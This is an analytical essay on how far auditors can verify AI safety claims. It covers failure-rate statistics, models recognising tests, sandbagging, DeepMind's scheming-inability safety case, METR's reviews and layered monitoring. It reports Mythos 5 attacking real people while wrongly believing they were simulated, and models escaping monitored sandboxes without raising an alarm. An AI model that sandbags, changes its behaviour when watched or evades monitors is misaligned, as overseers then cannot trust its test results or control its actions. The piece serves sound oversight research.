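The statistical rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on a model's failure rate at about 0.3% after 1,000 trials without a failure. That rate would mean about 3,000 failures in a million uses. The model may never fail, but if its failure rate were above 0.3%, it would pass all 1,000 trials less than 5% of the time.

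| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

To bound a model's failure rate at one in a million, an auditor would need about 3 million trials without a failure. If one failure occurred, the auditor would need about 4.7 million trials in total to reach the same bound.

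A developer could afford to run three million trials. At $1 each they would cost $3 million, which OpenAI recently took in every 40 minutes, and thousands of copies of a model can work at once. Checking the results would be harder. A person who spent five minutes on each transcript would need 250,000 hours, or about 125 working years, so the auditor would probably have another model do the checking. If that model missed one failure in five, the true upper bound on the failure rate would be a quarter higher.

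This method is impractical for rare catastrophes. In the earlier invented example of the FRONTIER Act's test, a developer's precautions were adequate if the yearly chance of a catastrophe was below 2%. If customers use the model a billion times a year, that limit is equivalent to one catastrophic use in 50 billion. Showing that the rate is below this limit would take 150 billion trials without a catastrophe, which is as many uses as the model would have in 150 years.

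A low failure rate is less reassuring when misuse is deliberate. If a safeguard fails on 0.3% of attempts, someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has about a 95% chance of getting through at least once.

### Why the formula flatters an AI model

The rule of three makes three assumptions that are each doubtful for AI: that the trials are independent, that they resemble real use, and that the model stays the same afterwards.

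Test writers often produce many variations on one scenario. If 1,000 trials consist of 20 versions each of 50 scenarios, and the model always behaves the same way within a scenario, the auditor has only 50 independent results. The upper bound is then about 6%, not 0.3%. The trials may also leave out situations that come up only after release, such as a task that runs for weeks or a tool built after the tests.

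Tests for dangerous abilities also show only what the testers managed to bring out of the model, a process researchers call elicitation. A high score proves that the model has an ability, but a low one may only mean that the testers used poor instructions or gave the model the wrong tools. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) says that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested more than 30 advanced models, and that better tools and supporting software consistently raised scores on its cybersecurity tests.

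Anthropic ran into this problem when it tested how much Mythos 5.2 could help teams of specialists with difficult scientific work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the results from the system card. In one scenario, about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants thought the task would have been impossible in 16 hours without the model, but no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The teams also had significant trouble with the software and tools around the model, and Anthropic did not necessarily blame the model for this. Teams using the same model might therefore have scored higher with better software.

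Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that the model had not crossed the next biological threshold, but asked what score would have shown that it had. He also doubted that the method would give advance warning of a model that does cross it. He called such decisions "a function of vibes", though he accepted that most turn out well.

A model could also deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a summary by the law firm CMS, says the AISI report found that models could sometimes do this when told to, but found no evidence that they did so unprompted. These findings date from December 2025, and models have become much more capable since.

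Brundage and colleagues warn that even an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as the developer changes the system. They want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds.

### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a crash-test dummy, an AI model can suspect that it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2, 2026) gives evidence that this happens often. In the institute's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought, according to a Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

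A model may consider that it might be in a test, dismiss the possibility, and do what it would have done anyway, so the 96% figure doesn't mean that Mythos 5.2 behaved differently in 96% of cases. But suppose that a model behaved perfectly whenever it considered that it might be in a test. (Nobody has shown that Mythos 5.2 does this.) Only about 40 of 1,000 clean trials would then be evidence of how it behaves at other times, and the upper bound on its failure rate at those times would be about 7%.

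Anthropic has tried to measure whether a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects what it does. It examined the model's internal signals during automated tests of its behaviour, and a judge model scored how far any awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, reports that 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 reached the level that counts as shaping a choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. The post objects that Anthropic says little about how the choices changed, or by how much. An auditor would need this information most, because the tests would still be useful if awareness made the model slightly more polite, but nearly worthless if it suppressed sabotage.

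*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models can spot a test when asked directly. The researchers collected 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, then asked 12 models to tell them apart. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the major companies did better than its predecessors.

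These scores measure an ability, not how often a model uses it. But Li and colleagues cite experiments in which altering the internal signals linked to test awareness changed a model's behaviour on safety tests, so awareness affects the results in at least some models. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which reports eight experiments on 37 open models, warns that benchmark-based safety claims can mislead unless they specify which aspect of awareness they measure.

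A model can behave worse, as well as better, when it suspects a test. During one of AISI's cybersecurity tests in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the test through software they relied on. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

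Järviniemi and colleagues advise developers against dismissing bad behaviour in a test on the grounds that the model thought nothing was real. This advice seems right, since Mythos 5 was wrong about what was real.

More realistic tests would help but may not solve the problem. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, the mathematician Maurice Chiodo argues for sampling a model's behaviour when it does not detect that it is being watched. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads the nonprofit laboratory Transluce, replies that random samples of real use do not reveal new problems before they happen. Transluce found that models respond a little differently depending on who appears to be talking to them. Older models' written reasoning sometimes revealed this, but newer models' reasoning no longer does.

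### How a safety case would support the claim

Tests alone cannot show that a catastrophe is unlikely enough, so a developer has to combine them with an argument. A safety case sets out that argument in steps. In 2025 Google DeepMind published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. A simplified version follows.

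| Step | Claim | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | People under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm unless they are exceptionally good at hiding what they do | Judgement, based on experience with human employees |
| 2 | A scheming model would therefore need the stealth of the most skilled humans, and also a basic understanding of its own situation | Step 1, plus expert opinion |
| 3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities | Tests on simplified tasks |
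| Conclusion | Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm by scheming | Follows if steps 2 and 3 are true |

The first step rests on judgement, and better tests of the model would not strengthen it. If a reviewer is 80% confident in that step, even perfect results in step 3 cannot make this argument more than 80% convincing.

Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months on DeepMind's safety case for scheming inability. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, praised the case as unusually explicit but criticized its first step as an "intuitive analogy" and offered counterexamples. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders into the market in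 45 minutes and cost over $460 million. In both incidents, a mistaken change got past ordinary controls without any stealth.

The examples are good but not decisive, because both were accidents and the Knight Capital loss was below the $1 billion that the reviewers used to define severe harm. The CrowdStrike case still shows that one accepted change can do enormous damage under normal oversight.

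Barrett and colleagues also judged the test results to be moderate evidence that the model did not reliably show the dangerous abilities on Google DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak evidence that it lacked them in real use. Google DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, defined "severe harm", or made clear whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google. Developers also work hard to give models some of the abilities that the safety case relies on them lacking, so its conclusion may not hold for long.

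The reviewers could see only what Google DeepMind had published, and some of the missing analysis may exist inside the company. METR has had more access to Anthropic's risk reports, and it has repeatedly agreed with Anthropic's conclusion while finding fault with the argument for it.

In its March review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was "very low but not negligible". But it considered several of the supporting claims weak and thought evaluation awareness might have made Anthropic's alignment tests less sensitive. METR also knew of minor misbehaviour that those tests had missed.

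Two months later METR (2026) reviewed the section on the danger of a model automating research in a separate document, Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff, which METR criticised for its small sample and coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests.

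In both cases, METR's confidence came partly from watching the model in public use. METR said it would have been less sure about sabotage if Opus 4.6 had not already been available for weeks without a major incident. An auditor who must decide before release does not have that evidence. A few weeks without a major incident are also much better evidence against common failures than against rare ones, just as 1,000 trials without a failure cannot rule out a failure rate of one in a million.

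Full access may not settle the matter either. In November 2026, after seeing extensive private data, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it.

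### How a certificate could do harm

Sceptics fear that a certificate would do more harm than good by falsely reassuring people, as the Nimrod safety case did about a dangerous aircraft. A simple calculation shows how this could happen even if nobody lies.

Suppose a customer is 80% confident that a model is safe, and keeps a human check that would stop 90% of an unsafe model's harmful actions. If an unsafe model would cause 100 units of harm without the check, it would cause 10 with it, so the expected harm is 20% of 10, or 2. An auditor then certifies the model using tests that an unsafe model passes almost as often as a safe one, so the customer's confidence should rise only to about 81%. If the customer treats the certificate as proof and drops the check, the expected harm rises to 19% of 100, or 19, which is more than nine times what it was before, even though the certificate provided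 slight evidence of safety.

Dropping the check would make sense only if the customer were at least 98% confident that the model was safe. For a passed audit to justify that confidence, a safe model would have to be about 12 times as likely to pass as an unsafe one. Nobody can show that current tests for hidden misalignment come close to that ratio.

Developers can write a safety case only to confirm a decision they have already made, which engineers call "paper safety." *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that AI developers risk this because most proposed AI safety cases concentrate on testing a finished model before release. In the nuclear and aerospace industries, engineers start the case when they begin the design and maintain it until they retire the system. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues that developers should focus on gathering evidence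 instead, because writing safety cases harms people's reasoning. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of gathering evidence throughout development.

### Certifying a smaller claim

Auditors can avoid much of the problem by certifying less. An auditor might report that a named version of a model, with its filters on, failed none of 1,000 tasks drawn at random from June's customer requests. The upper bound on its failure rate would be 0.3% as long as customers kept making similar requests. That report would help a bank decide whether to let the model answer customers' questions. It would not cover catastrophes, and the auditor could give it an expiry date.

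The customer in the earlier calculation might still read this as a general approval, but the risk is smaller if the certificate states its limit first. An AI Assurance Level would also help by showing how deeply the auditor had looked. But even an audit that earns a high level may use methods that cannot find the problems that matter.

A better reply to the sceptics is that no regulator of dangerous technology relies on product tests alone. Guidance for certifying large airliners sets a target of less than about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Proving that by flying would take 3 billion hours without such a failure, or more than 340,000 years for one aircraft. Regulators instead accept a calculation based on the failure rates of the parts. If three independent systems each fail once in 1,000 hours, the chance that all three fail in the same hour is one in a billion. Feakins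 and colleagues write that aircraft are safe because of decisions throughout their development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash".

An AI developer could make a similar argument by adding layers of protection. Suppose tests show that a model misbehaves in at most 0.3% of uses, and that a separate monitor misses at most 0.3% of the misbehaviour. If these failures are independent, the monitor will miss misbehaviour in at most about nine uses in a million. A few thousand trials might be enough to support each 0.3% figure.

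Monitors are not that good yet. AISI told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, closed environments that restrict what a program can do, while a monitor checked only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models, 凤凰网科技 reports. This pre-release version had its safeguards off. It refused the task in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all of the most complicated escapes.

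If the monitor missed 45% of the misbehaviour, the figure of nine in a million would rise to 1,350 in a million. Reading a model's written reasoning should help, but models can increasingly solve problems without writing their reasoning down. GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without showing any working. For earlier models the limit was about six minutes. The layers may also share a weakness, especially if the monitor is a similar model that the same trick would fool. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in AISI's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than they expected.

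The aviation comparison therefore supports the form of the argument more than its current use for AI. Aircraft engineers know how often a pump fails and usually why, and they can check their methods against decades of flights and accident investigations. AI developers have few comparable records, and nobody can yet say how much a given training method reduces the chance of hidden misalignment. Barrett and colleagues nevertheless recommend that reviewers examine how a company works as well as its test results, as regulators do in aviation and nuclear power. Auditors can already do this. If two companies have the same test scores, the one where nobody has ever been able to delay a release is probably more dangerous than the one with a committee that has done so.

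Stating the uncertainty is also useful. According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated that AI had sped up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. A regulator who had decided in advance to act at a factor of 2 would know from that range that the matter was urgent and unsettled, but could not have learned either from the words "low risk". An insurer could base its premium on the upper end of the range, which would give the developer a reason to pay for research that narrowed it.

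Publishing the evidence behind the estimate would help most, because other experts could then disagree with specific steps in the reasoning. Cotra argues that safety standards cannot develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgement. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other AI developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but the redaction leaves outsiders depending on METR's judgement as well as Anthropic's.

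### Which claims an auditor can verify now

The four kinds of safety claim differ greatly in how far an auditor with full access could verify them today.

| Claim | Verifiable at the end of 2026? | What the auditor still could not settle |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure: what the developer did | Yes | Whether staff ran other tests outside the logged systems |
| Compliance: whether it followed its framework | Yes where the framework gives dates, numbers and names; otherwise partly | Whether the developer met a promise to do what was "appropriate" |
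| Measurement: what a test showed | Partly | Whether the score reflects the model's full ability, or its behaviour in use |
| Adequacy: whether the remaining risk is acceptable | No for catastrophic risk; partly for common failures in a narrow, stable use | How likely a rare catastrophe is, and whether the model hides its intentions |

If a model does something dangerous in a test, an auditor can verify that it has the ability, even if the test is poor. Doubts about measurement mostly concern results that suggest a model is safe. OpenAI's statement that GPT-6 Astra had reached its "Critical" level in cybersecurity is therefore easier to support than a statement that another model had not reached it.

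Auditors could give a separate opinion on each kind of claim, and decline to give one on adequacy where the evidence is too weak. Auditors of online platforms already withhold some conclusions for lack of evidence. A developer might dislike paying for a report that leaves the most important question unanswered, but a customer who saw that the auditor had given no opinion on adequacy would have a reason to keep the human check.
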